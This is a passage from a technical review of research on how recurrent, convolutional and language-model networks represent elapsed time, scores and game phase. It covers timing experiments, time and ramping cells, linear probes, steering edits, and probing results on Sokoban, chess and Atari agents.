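The memoryless agent did far worse here than in the gaze experiment, possibly because the rules of the kitchen require it to return to the oven to collect the soup. While the soup cooks, the agent could walk along a path that makes its position depend on the time. But when it returns, it may stand on the same square after a short wait as after a long one. The two frames would then be identical, and a memoryless agent could not choose different counters. It could succeed only by approaching the oven from different squares after short and long waits. Pednekar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

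The agents were also tested on durations between the two they had trained on. In agents with larger recurrent layers, the share of deliveries to the "long" counter rose gradually with the duration. The switch came closer to the geometric mean of the two training durations (about 8.5 for 3 and 24 steps) than to their average (13.5). Psychologists associate a switch at the geometric mean with a logarithmic sense of time, because the geometric mean is halfway between the two durations on a logarithmic scale. But training never rewarded a particular answer for intermediate durations, so the switching point is a by-product of how the network learned the two extremes.

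In another task, the agent can take the soup only after a hidden target time, but there is no penalty for trying too early. Trying at every step is an optimal strategy that needs no clock, and the memoryless agent did roughly this. With a target of 24 steps, it first tried after 0.8 steps on average, compared with 23.7 for the LSTM with 256 units and 16.9 for the CTRNN of the same size.

Pednekar and colleagues interpret late first checks as a sign of internal timekeeping. But they count only the unbroken series of checks that ends with the agent taking the soup. An agent that alternated between checking and moving would score at or just above the target without keeping time. The bisection task is better evidence because the correct counter depends on the duration.

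In the kitchen, an agent may also need to track more than one elapsed time. When several ovens started at separate times, the larger recurrent agents succeeded on 79% of bisection tasks with two ovens but about 25% with three. No training run reached the required performance with three ovens, whereas 56% of runs did when all the ovens started together. An agent can time ovens that start together with a single count, which it reads whenever one of them finishes, but for ovens that start separately it needs either a count for each or one count and a record of each starting time.

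Adding more durations favoured the CTRNN. When the oven's appearance indicated which of five durations to produce, within a tolerance, 83% of CTRNN runs learned the task within the training budget, compared with 42% of LSTM runs. But when even a single duration had to be exact, the CTRNNs consistently failed, while all the LSTMs succeeded. Pednekar and colleagues did not examine activity inside the networks, so the reason for this difference is unclear.

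### Oscillating units, time cells and ramping cells

An earlier study by the same group did look inside an agent. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained separate agents to watch a video and mark every 2nd, 3rd, 4th or 5th frame. The part of the network that chooses actions has a convolutional encoder followed by a 256-unit LSTM, which is again separate from the maps.

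In the agent that marked every fourth frame, the LSTM units oscillated with a period of four frames. The first principal component, which accounted for 56% of their variation, had the same period. The units with the largest weights for the marking action oscillated most strongly and peaked on the frames the agent marked. In a version of the task that began with a red frame, these strong oscillations appeared only after that frame.

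Some oscillation is unavoidable in this task. A linear layer computes the action scores directly from the LSTM units, so their weighted sum must peak every fourth frame if the agent is to succeed. Most of the variation in the layer follows this rhythm, which is more informative than the presence of an oscillation. An oscillation suits the task better than a steadily rising count because the agent needs only the time since its last mark.

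The trained agent could keep time without the video. It earned the maximum reward of 5 on a blank video and 4.35 on random frames. But agents trained from scratch on blank, constant or random videos failed to learn. The researchers infer that agents need coherent visual input to develop their timekeeping. Not all recurrent agents need it, however, since other experiments found precise time codes in LSTMs whose input stayed constant throughout the interval.

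In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) ran experiments of this kind with 50 agents per task. In their timing task, the agent receives two stimuli lasting between 10 and 40 steps and reports which was longer. In their memory task, it receives one of two stimuli, waits for 40 steps and chooses the other one. The input is a one-hot list rather than an image, so these agents have no convolutional encoder, and the list goes directly to an LSTM of 128 units.

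The researchers classified the units by criteria from neuroscience. Time cells are active at particular moments in an interval, and a unit counted as one if its activity carried more information about time than chance would produce. Ramping cells steadily increase or decrease their activity, and a unit counted as one if its average activity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with a straight line. Both types appeared in both tasks, and a unit could belong to both. Ramping cells were more common in the timing task.

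Lin and colleagues tested whether these units mattered in two ways. In the lesion experiments, they set chosen units to zero at every step, which also disturbed the other units through the recurrent connections. In the silencing experiments, they let the LSTM run normally and zeroed the chosen units only in the copy of its activity sent to the later layers. Performance fell in both cases, but many more units had to be silenced than lesioned to have an effect. Most of the damage from lesions therefore came from disrupting the remaining units.

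Removing time cells or ramping cells had the same effect as removing random units. The researchers conclude that the network spreads the relevant information widely. However, time and ramping cells made up a much larger share of the units than they do in animal brains, so a random selection would also have included many of them, and the comparison could hardly have revealed a special role for either type.

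*Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception* (Huang, Lin and Richards, 2022), an earlier study, used the same duration comparison with an LSTM of 512 units and no convolutional encoder. A decoder recovered the elapsed time from the units with 99.56% accuracy. The decoder was about equally accurate on trials the agent got right and trials it got wrong, as in the 2023 experiments. The researchers interpret this to mean that encoding time is separate from judging duration.

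This result shows that the agent's errors did not come from losing track of the time since a stimulus began. The agent could still depend on the elapsed-time code, because it must also store the first duration, compare it with the second and choose an action, and a mistake at any of these stages would leave the code intact.

Huang and colleagues also found that most units peaked after the same number of steps whether the stimulus was short or long, instead of stretching their activity to fit. This is inevitable for the first stimulus, because a 15-step stimulus and a 40-step one provide identical input for the first 15 steps, so the network cannot yet respond differently.

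### Why time codes appear where no timing is required

The duration comparison includes a fixed delay between the stimuli, which the agent doesn't need to measure. Huang and colleagues could decode the elapsed time perfectly during this delay too. Lin and colleagues trained agents on a version of the memory task in which the left choice was always correct, and time cells and ramping cells still appeared even though the agent had nothing to remember.

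A recurrent network can keep track of elapsed time without a clock partly because its state keeps changing after a stimulus, even when its input is constant. Suppose a unit starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its activity at each step, so its value after $t$ steps is $0.9^t$. This value is different at every step, so the elapsed time can be read from it even though the unit's purpose is not to keep time. The changes shrink from 0.1 at the first step to 0.0016 at the fortieth, which makes later moments harder to distinguish. In the agents of Lin and colleagues, the time cells also became less precise towards the end of the delay.

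Two decaying units are enough to produce a time cell. If one decays as $e^{-t/10}$ and the other as $e^{-t/5}$, their difference starts at 0, peaks after about 7 steps and then fades. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025) build a memory on this principle in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*. One layer contains units that decay at different fixed rates, and the next combines them with fixed weights into units that peak one after another. The later a unit peaks, the wider its peak. In their task with three-dimensional scenes, the network flattens the output of a convolutional encoder before it reaches this memory. Their agents learned robustly over a wide range of time scales, unlike agents with an LSTM. The time cells are part of the design, so they provide no evidence about what training produces.

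Evidence from untrained networks supports this explanation for time cells. Lin and colleagues found that almost all their LSTM units met the criterion before any training. Deverett and colleagues trained an agent whose LSTM kept its random initial weights, and it learned to reproduce intervals as well as the ordinary recurrent agent did. Random recurrent activity can evidently be used to track time if the layers around it learn to use it.

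Ramping cells need another explanation, because the untrained networks had none. Lin and colleagues propose that they result from learning discounted values. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at the end of a 40-step delay and $\gamma = 0.99$. After $t$ steps of the delay, the value is

$$v(t) = 0.99^{\,40-t},$$

which rises from 0.67 at the start to 0.82 halfway through and 1 at the end. This is almost a straight line. The input doesn't change during the delay, so a value head can produce the rise only if the recurrent layer supplies something that changes with time. An accurate value estimate in this task is itself a clock, since the number of steps left is $\ln v / \ln 0.99$.

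To test the proposal, Lin and colleagues trained agents with separate recurrent networks for the policy and the value. Ramping cells were common in the value network and almost absent from the policy network, whose units oscillated instead. This is good evidence that learning values encourages ramps, although many of the split agents failed to learn the task and were left out of the comparison. The result also fits the oscillations in the video agent, where Pednekar and colleagues analysed only the action network, but this is weak support because that task required a rhythmic action anyway.

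A ramping time signal learned through value training doesn't necessarily affect the agent's actions, because the value head doesn't choose them. But if the value and policy heads share a recurrent layer, the policy can also learn to use the signal.

Some apparent time codes may represent something else that changes with time. Lin and colleagues tested this with a version of the memory task in which the agent could walk around a small arena during the delay. The agent has a two-layer convolutional encoder followed by an LSTM of 256 units, many of which were active at consistent times. Shuffling the time labels did not significantly reduce the information that the units carried ($p = 0.117$), but shuffling the locations did. If the agent takes a similar route in every trial, a unit that responds to one place will also be active at one time. The agent may still have a weaker code for time itself,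 but the result is a reason for caution about time codes in agents that move.

### Recurrent vectors and recurrent maps

In all of these agents that have memory, it is a vector separate from any spatial map.

| Agent | Convolutional encoder | Memory | Timing signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deverett and colleagues, recurrent | Yes | Vector of 128 units | Count that rises and falls |
| Deverett and colleagues, feedforward | Yes | None | Position of the gaze |
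| Huang and colleagues | No | Vector of 512 units | Time cells |
| Lin and colleagues, main tasks | No | Vector of 128 units | Time cells and ramping cells |
| Lin and colleagues, arena | Yes | Vector of 256 units | Time tuning, mostly explained by location |
| Pednekar and colleagues, video | Yes | Vector of 256 units | Oscillating units |
| Pednekar and colleagues, kitchen | Yes | None, or a vector of 8 to 256 units | Not examined |
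| Kabir and colleagues, three-dimensional task | Yes | Vector | Time cells by design |

The DRC's memory is a map, so these experiments don't show how it would keep time. Its update rule does show that it could. At each tick, the cell state on a square becomes $f c + i j$. If $f$ is close to 1 and $ij$ is a small constant $\varepsilon$, the square accumulates a count:

$$c_n = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-f^n}{1-f}.$$

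Every square can run this count on its own, because the same amount of time has passed everywhere and each channel's learned bias can supply the constant. A score, by contrast, requires information to travel across the map.

The count would grow more slowly over time. With $f = 0.99$ and three ticks per move, it reaches 60% of its upper limit after 30 moves, 84% after 60 and 97% after 120. Early steps would therefore be much easier to distinguish than late ones. A value of $f$ closer to 1 would make the count more linear, and a grid-wise probe could read it from any square.

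## When a scalar is a single linear direction and when it is not

If the DRC kept a count that built up on every square, its activations would move steadily in one direction, whereas time cells would become active one after another. A linear probe could read the elapsed time in either case, so a probe's success doesn't show how a network stores a number or whether the network uses it.

### Reading, direction and effect

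Researchers who call a quantity "linearly represented" may mean any of these:

- A linear probe can predict the quantity from the activations.
- The activations move along a single direction as the quantity changes.
- Pushing the activations along that direction changes the network's behaviour as a real change in the quantity would.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, only 5 of them from before 2023. A strong version of the hypothesis holds that every feature a network uses is a direction, and a weak version holds that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but almost nothing can refute the weak one because it allows for features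 that fail the test. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify one model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and to separate whether the feature can be read from that layer from whether later layers use it.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes for several parts of the DRC's plan, then edited the network's activations to change what each probe read. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases the probe finds. A perfect probe scores 100.

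| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that changed the action accordingly |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Next box the agent will push | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |

The success rates of the edits differ far more than the F1 scores do. But a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researchers edited only one square at a time. The other squares still encoded the old plan and could have overridden the change.

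A quantity can also have an exact direction without affecting a particular output. For example, the mineral count in FullyConv has an exact direction but cannot change where the agent clicks.

### Ramps, tuned units and circles

The simplest code for time is a ramp, where each step adds the same vector $v$, so the activations at step $t$ are $a_0 + t\,v$. A probe can recover the time exactly, and adding $10v$ gives the activations for ten steps later.

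Suppose ten units are each tuned to one of ten moments, so that at moment 3 the third unit is 1 and the others are 0. A probe with weights 1, 2, …, 10 also reads the time exactly. But going from moment 3 to 4 turns the third unit off and the fourth on, while going from 4 to 5 turns the fourth off and the fifth on. Each step is in a different direction, so the path through the states bends at every moment.

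Editing along the probe's weights moves the activations off this path. The squares of the ten weights add up to 385, so the smallest edit that changes the reading from 3 to 7 adds 4/385 of each weight to its unit. The third unit goes from 1 to 1.03 and the seventh from 0 to 0.07. The probe now outputs 7, but the third unit is still by far the most active, so a later layer that responds to the most active unit would behave as it does at moment 3. A working edit has to subtract the typical activations for moment 3 and add those for moment 7.

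A circular code represents time by an angle, $\theta = 2\pi t/T$, with one unit holding $\cos\theta$ and another $\sin\theta$. The two values together determine every moment of the period $T$. A linear probe can nevertheless recover only part of the information. If all moments are equally common, the variance of $\theta$ is $\pi^2/3$, the variance of $\sin\theta$ is $1/2$, and their covariance is −1. The cosine has no covariance with $\theta$ and doesn't help. The best linear probe therefore has

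$$R^2 = \frac{(-1)^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{\pi^2}{3}} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61.$$

With a period of 100 steps, this probe outputs $50 - 31.8\sin\theta$, which is 50 at the start, about 18 at step 25, 50 again at step 50 and about 82 at step 75. Steering with this probe also fails. At step 25 the state is $(0, 1)$, and raising the reading from 18 to 50 moves it to $(0, 0)$, the centre of the circle, which is equally far from the states at all time steps.

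If the network also has waves that complete two and three cycles in the same period, R² rises to $\tfrac{6}{\pi^2}\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19\right)$, or about 0.83. A code that covers only half the circle has an even higher R² of $96/\pi^4$, about 0.99, because the cosine then falls from 1 to −1 without rising again.

R² can even rank codes in the wrong order. A DRC square could accumulate a count that rises along a single direction but levels off. With $f = 0.99$, as in the earlier example, a linear probe on that count has an R² of only 0.83 over 120 moves.

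| Code for time | R² of the best linear probe | Share of the variation along the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Steady ramp | 1 | 100% |
| Ramp that levels off | 0.83 | 100% |
| Ten tuned units | 1 | 11% |
| Half a circle | 0.99 | 84% |
| Full circle | 0.61 | 50% |

The right-hand column is the better test of whether a quantity has a single direction. Researchers can estimate it by averaging the activations at each value of the quantity and measuring how much of the variation between these averages lies along one line. But in a real agent, other things change with time. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that factors that occur together in the data can contaminate a recovered direction. For example, a probe for the move number in Go could rely entirely on the number of stones, in which case even a perfectly straight line would be a direction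 for the number of stones rather than the move number.

### Directions on a map

On a convolutional map, "a direction" can mean several things. The network might add the same vector at every square where it uses the number. The number might have a direction only in pooled space, after averaging each channel over the board. Or it might correspond to a pattern over the flattened map, with different weights at different squares. A shared local vector always gives a direction in pooled space, and any direction in pooled space is also a flattened pattern with the same weights at every square. Neither implication holds in reverse. For instance, the checkerboard in Leela Zero is a flattened pattern that averaging nearly erases.

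Grid-wise and pooled probes differ in a way that a short derivation makes clear. Let $a(i,j)$ be the list of activations at one of $N$ squares. A linear probe on the averages computes

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} a(i,j)\right) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\big(w \cdot a(i,j) + b\big).$$

The right-hand side applies the same local readout at every square and averages the results. The average can be exact even if no single square represents the scalar and each local readout predicts it poorly. Suppose a Go network has a channel that is 1 where Black will own a point and −1 where White will. The pooled probe gives Black's lead exactly. If the 361 points were independent and equally variable, a single point would predict the lead with an R² of 1/361, or 0.003. Real points aren't independent, but even an average correlation of 0.1 between them would raise this only to about 0.10.

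The smallest edit for a pooled probe adds the same vector at every intersection. To raise Black's lead by 10 points, it adds about 0.028 to the ownership of each intersection, whereas in a real game five intersections would change from White to Black. A value head that averages the ownership channel responds identically to both changes. A layer that responds only where ownership passes some threshold might respond to the five changed intersections but not to the edit. The edit could therefore change the value estimate correctly without changing the policy.

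### Game phase as a gate

Game phase raises a further difficulty, because its main use is to change how much other features matter. Earlier versions of the chess engine Stockfish had a handwritten "classical" evaluation that makes this explicit. In the source code that Debian distributes, the engine computes a middlegame score $m$ and an endgame score $e$ for every position, then blends them:

$$v = p\,m + (1-p)\,s\,e.$$

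Here $p$ is the phase, which is 1 in the middlegame and 0 in the endgame, and $s$ is a factor that shrinks the endgame score when a win is difficult. Some features count in only one phase. The bonus for controlling space appears only in $m$, and the distance from the kings to a passed pawn appears only in $e$.

According to a forum discussion, *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit*, the phase depends linearly on the remaining pieces between two material limits, 15,258 and 3,915. Within those limits, a pooled linear probe on the piece planes could therefore recover the phase exactly, as it recovers the rook count.

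Using it is harder. As *Tapered Eval*, a page on chess programming, explains, a king should stay behind its pawns in the middlegame and become active in the endgame. The tables of a different engine, in docs.rs' *timecat 1.52.0*, give these scores:

| King's square | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| e4, in the centre | −40 | +40 |
| g1, behind the pawns | +30 | −40 |

Suppose a network scores a position by adding one term for the king's square and another for the phase. Then the score for e4 minus the score for g1 must be the same in both phases, but the correct differences are −70 and +80. The best additive fit is off by 37.5 points on every entry in the table and scores e4 5 points higher than g1 in both phases.

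If $c$ is 1 for a king on e4 and 0 for a king on g1, the correct score is

$$-40 + 70p + 80c - 150\,cp.$$

The last term is a product, so the phase gates the value of the king's square. A network can still store $p$ along one direction and form the product in a later layer with a ReLU, $cp = \max(0,\, c + p - 1)$, as in the Stratego example. Adding to $p$ before that ReLU changes the preferred square once $p$ passes about 0.53. Adding a fixed vector after the ReLU, just before a linear output, shifts both scores equally, so the preferred square stays the same.

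This can mislead a researcher who measures only average effects. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 lowers the score of e4 by 80 and raises the score of g1 by 70. If the two squares are equally common, the average change is −5, so a direction that reverses the network's preference appears to do almost nothing. Averaging separately for each king square would reveal the effect.

Stockfish also uses one of its clocks as a gate, multiplying its evaluation by $(100-n)/100$, where $n$ is the no-progress count in single moves. At $n = 40$, an evaluation of +200 becomes +120 and one of −200 becomes −120. Increasing the count therefore lowers the evaluation for a player who is ahead and raises it for a player who is behind.

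The player to move can be a gate too. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on a transformer trained on Othello game records. Linear probes that distinguished black pieces from white ones were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes that distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. The same could happen with a score. Suppose a network stores the lead from the current player's perspective, and a researcher probes this activation for Black's lead. If each side is to move equally often and neither tends to be ahead, the positive relationship on Black's turns cancels the negative one on White's, and R² is 0. Probing for the current player's lead would give an R² of 1.

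Programmers wrote Stockfish's formulas, but a convolutional network could reach similar evaluations without computing $p$. It might have one channel for active kings in endgames and another for exposed kings in middlegames. Phase could then be read from the combination of channels, but there would be no single variable to adjust to change it.

### The value just before the output

The value, like KataGo's expected score, has a linear direction by design. The value head usually ends with a linear layer followed by a squashing function such as tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. If $h$ is the last hidden layer, the number before squashing is $z = w \cdot h + b$. A linear probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$ recovers $z$ exactly, and adding $\Delta\, w/\lVert w \rVert^2$ to $h$ raises $z$ by exactly $\Delta$ in every position. The effect on the value is uneven because of the squashing.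 With tanh, raising $z$ from 0 to 1 takes the value from 0 to 0.76, while raising it from 2 to 3 takes the value only from 0.96 to 0.995. In a head that outputs win and loss probabilities through a softmax, the difference between the two weight vectors is an exact direction for the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

So the network's own estimate can be read and steered at this layer in any trained network, good or bad. The actual outcome of the game may still not be readable, because the estimate may be wrong. The hidden activations also need not move in a straight line as the value rises, because positions with different values can differ in many directions that $w$ ignores. This argument does not apply to earlier layers.

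The theory for language models has a similar limit. According to Lee and colleagues, the main mathematical arguments for linear representations cover only the last layer, just before the linear step that scores the next word. But experiments have usually found the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

### Straight and curved codes in language models

There is evidence of both linear and nonlinear representations in language models. Lee and colleagues list linear representations of latitude, longitude, book release dates and sentiment, as well as circular ones for days and months and spiral ones for numbers.

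In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) count a feature as needing several dimensions if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would be separable in this sense, but a circle is not, because knowing the cosine leaves only two possible values for the sine. The team found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to answer questions such as which day is two days after Monday. In the early layers, moving the model's state to another day on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer's activations. Engels and colleagues note that such a circle is still "linear" in a looser sense, since it lies in a two-dimensional subspace.

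The circle may not be continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B around it at a constant speed from an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the circle consisted of seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the state towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted it by at most 6.3°, about as much as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving along the difference between "late" and "early" outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model thus has a usable direction for the time of day and a ring of separate states for the day of the week.

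The closest parallel to counting steps is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, counts the characters in a line of text to decide where to break it. A linear probe recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, but points spaced evenly along half a circle would give almost exactly the same value. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Ten features cover this curve, each active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Replacing the average activations for one count with those for another, within the six dimensions, changed where the model broke the line.

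Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. First, a straight line has to be very long to keep 150 values clearly apart, while a curve can separate them without large activations. Second, the model has to detect when the count approaches the width of the line of text, and its attention layers compare vectors using dot products. On a straight line, the product keeps growing with the count, but for two points on a circle it is $\cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, which peaks when they match. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variation for the number of characters remaining in the line of text, which has a smaller range of fewer than 40 values.

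Open models have similar curves. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), linear probes for the character count had R² values from 0.36 to 0.87. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two main components trace a full circle over about 155 characters, and the test lines were 150 characters long. A linear probe that used only an even circle of that length could reach an R² of about 0.6 at most. The actual probe reached 0.79, so it must also use other components.

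Recurrent networks can also store values nonlinearly without a curve of this kind. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks with gated memory to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. Small networks stored the symbols at different magnitudes in the same dimensions, much as a number like 273 stores its digits. A number determines its tens digit, but no linear function of the number outputs that digit. In a network with 48 units, edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked, while edits based on magnitude worked 83% of the time. With 1,024 units, the linear edits worked every time.

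### What to expect in a convolutional agent

Some of the reasons for a network to use a curved code are weaker in a convolutional agent. An ordinary convolution doesn't compare two vectors by multiplying them, and a ReLU applied to the difference between two ramps can detect when one exceeds the other. Agents may also need less resolution. For example, the DRC trained with a random time limit, so it gained little from distinguishing step 57 from step 58.

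Averaging over the map's squares can also make a slow ramp easier to detect. The DRC's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so a steady ramp over 120 steps can rise by at most 0.017 per step in any one channel. Other activity on a square could easily hide this change. But all 100 squares can hold a copy of the ramp, and if the disturbances on different squares are independent, averaging the copies makes the disturbances ten times smaller. A language model's activations at a single word don't contain copies that can be averaged in this way.

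*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) provides some direct support for linear representation in robot control. In a pretrained robot policy, linear probes and linear steering of physical quantities remained competitive with much more flexible nonlinear methods. However, that policy is built on a language model, and physical quantities such as position are different from a clock or a score.

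The case against a single direction is strongest for elapsed time. The timing experiments on recurrent agents found time cells and oscillating units as well as ramps. The DRC also has only 32 memory cells per layer at each square, fewer than the smallest network Csordás and colleagues tested, although it can spread information over many squares. Komi is a better candidate for a single direction, since KataGo's first layer gives it one and the residual connections can preserve it. Game phase may well have a readable direction too, but its effect should depend on the position, so adding the same vector in every position and checking for the same response would probably miss it.

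## What probes have recovered from game-playing networks

Researchers have trained probes on agents that play Sokoban, Atari games, capture-the-flag and chess to recover quantities such as the expected reward, the score, the clock and who is ahead. The probes' accuracy ranges from barely better than guessing to almost perfect. High accuracy may reflect something the network computed, but it can also come from the raw image or from another quantity that changes at the same time, so each result needs a suitable baseline.

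### The value estimate in Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the number the DRC's critic outputs. They recorded activations while the network played hard levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Each probe read one of the three recurrent layers.

| Probe | Inputs | R², depending on the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened | 6,400 | 97.7% to 99.7% |
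| Pooled (mean of each channel) | 64 | 95.2% to 99.5% |
| Grid-wise | 64 | 41.0% to 79.2% |

By design, the critic's last hidden layer has an exact linear direction for the value, but these probes use the earlier feature maps, where such a direction isn't guaranteed. The pooled probe does almost as well as the flattened one with a hundredth of the inputs, so nearly all the information about the value is in the channel averages, which don't depend on where anything is.

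The researchers think that both probes are probably counting the squares the agent will step on, because this number "almost fully determines the value". The reward scheme makes this plausible. Suppose one box is left and the agent will finish in $n$ steps. Each step costs 0.1 points, placing the last box earns 1 and finishing the level earns 10. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in training, the value is

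$$V(n) = 11 \cdot 0.97^{\,n-1} - 0.1\,\frac{1-0.97^n}{1-0.97}.$$

This gives 10.9 with one step left, 7.5 with ten, 2.6 with 30 and −1.0 with 60. The curve bends, but a linear function of $n$ fits it well, with an R² of about 0.99 if $n$ is spread evenly between 0 and 30 and about 0.95 if it is spread evenly between 0 and 60. A count of the remaining steps could therefore account for most of the probes' accuracy.

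A count of squares can be lower than the number of steps, because the agent may cross the same square several times. The probes could also use the number of boxes not yet on a target, which affects the value and is visible in the image.

The path channels could supply the count, as Taufeeque and colleagues suggested in 2025. The network has 59 of them, and their activations do not weaken as a path gets longer, so the plan's length cannot be read from any single square. This supports the counting explanation because it shows that the network has what it would need to count, but how the critic uses these channels is still conjecture. A direct test would be to activate ten extra squares in the path channels when 20 steps remain. By the formula, the critic's output should fall from about 4.6 to about 2.6.

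The grid-wise results are surprisingly high for a quantity that requires counting. If the 100 squares were independent and equally informative, one square would give an R² of only about 1%, so information about the whole plan must be available at many squares. Pool-and-inject could put it there, since it copies channel averages to every square, and a path channel's average activation rises with the number of active squares. Strong correlations between squares could have a similar effect. The researchers also checked whether the grid-wise probe was decoding the values of different plans, but found no evidence of this.

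### A probe that nearly failed

The DRC sometimes walks in a cycle, returning to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in such a cycle. The probe had an F1 score of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes".

About 7% of the steps in the data belonged to cycles. This follows from the 12.8% F1 of always answering "yes", which equals $2p/(1+p)$ when a share $p$ of the steps belong to cycles. An F1 of 31% could mean, for example, that 69% of the steps the probe flagged were not in cycles and that it missed 69% of the steps that were. The researchers conclude that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle.

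The cycles appear to be purposeful. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps before acting, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. The plan was also unusually poor when cycles began. At those steps, the probe for box movements had an F1 of 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes where the agent was not in a cycle. The agent may pace whenever its plan is incomplete, in which case it would not need a separate variable for pacing.

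But the probe's training data may have left out the most useful examples. On medium-difficulty levels, most cycles start in the first five steps, which the researchers excluded. The label also depends partly on the future, because a step belongs to a cycle only if the agent later returns to the same state. The low score is good evidence against an easily readable signal after the first five steps, but weaker evidence against one during them.

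### Scores, clocks and flags on the screen

Unlike plan length, which has to be computed, the score in an Atari game is displayed on screen. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark to measure how well convolutional networks encode scores and other game variables. An Atari console keeps the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory, and the researchers used annotated source code to work out what the bytes mean. They labelled 308 variables in 22 games, of which 49 were displayed quantities such as scores, clocks and life counts.

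Each network turned a single frame into 256 numbers. The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear classifier for every variable on 35,000 frames. The classifier had 256 outputs, one for each value that a byte can take. These are the average F1 scores on frames from a trained player:

| Network | Score, clock, lives and display | Agent's position | Small objects' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
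| None (always the most common value) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Best self-supervised (ST-DIM) | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Trained on the labels | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

The untrained network's 0.44 is the most important baseline in the table. Its random convolutions preserve much of the image, and the digits always appear in the same place, so a linear classifier can often recover them. Training with ST-DIM therefore improved on the untrained network by 0.36, a smaller gain than the 0.75 over always guessing the most common value. The untrained network did better on frames from a player that acted at random, with 0.58, against 0.87 for ST-DIM and 0.91 for the network trained on the labels. Random play probably produces a narrower range of scores.

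How well a network encodes time depends heavily on what it was trained to do. ST-DIM trains a network to pick out, from a set of frames, the one that follows a given frame. A visible clock is very useful for this because it almost identifies the frame. In Boxing, probes of ST-DIM reached an F1 of 0.92 for the clock but at most 0.56 for any coordinate of the two boxers. For a variational autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the image, the clock's F1 was only 0.03. Digits cover few pixels, so getting them wrong adds little to the reconstruction error.

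None of the networks in the table learned to play. In a separate experiment, Anand and colleagues probed agents trained for 50 million frames with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Probes on the agents' features had a mean F1 of 0.27 across all types of variable. This was better than always choosing the most common value (0.11) but worse than probing an untrained network (0.38). The trained agent scored below the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games, tied in Asteroids and did better only in Tennis.

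Some of these agents had learned very little. In Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, they earned no reward, and probes of their features did about as well as always guessing the most common value. But the Boxing agent averaged 93 points per game, and probes of its features had an F1 of only 0.12. This figure is the average for three groups of variables: the agent's position, the opponent's position, and the clock and scores. The clock and scores could therefore have averaged at most 0.36, even if the probes had scored zero on both positions. The researchers did not break down the results for the other games by type of variable, and they describe the experiment as preliminary.

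Training for reward may remove details that don't help the agent choose actions or predict reward. The benchmark also counts only exact values as correct. Suppose an agent tracks a clock that runs from 120 to 0, with a typical error of 2 units. A probe that predicts the number would have an R² above 0.99, but the estimate would round to the exact value only about 20% of the time. The agent would score poorly on the benchmark even though its estimate is accurate enough for most purposes. A high F1 doesn't show that the network represents the variable along a single linear direction, because the classifier has separate weights for every value.

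Games also display simple facts that are not numbers. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues studied agents that play capture-the-flag in a three-dimensional video game (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). The team that captures more flags in five minutes wins. A convolutional encoder processes the agent's first-person view and passes the result to two LSTMs, one updating less often than the other.

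The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag. They asked each one at five points, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. They trained logistic regressions, which are linear probes for yes-or-no questions, on the LSTMs' states in 4.5 million situations. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 50%.

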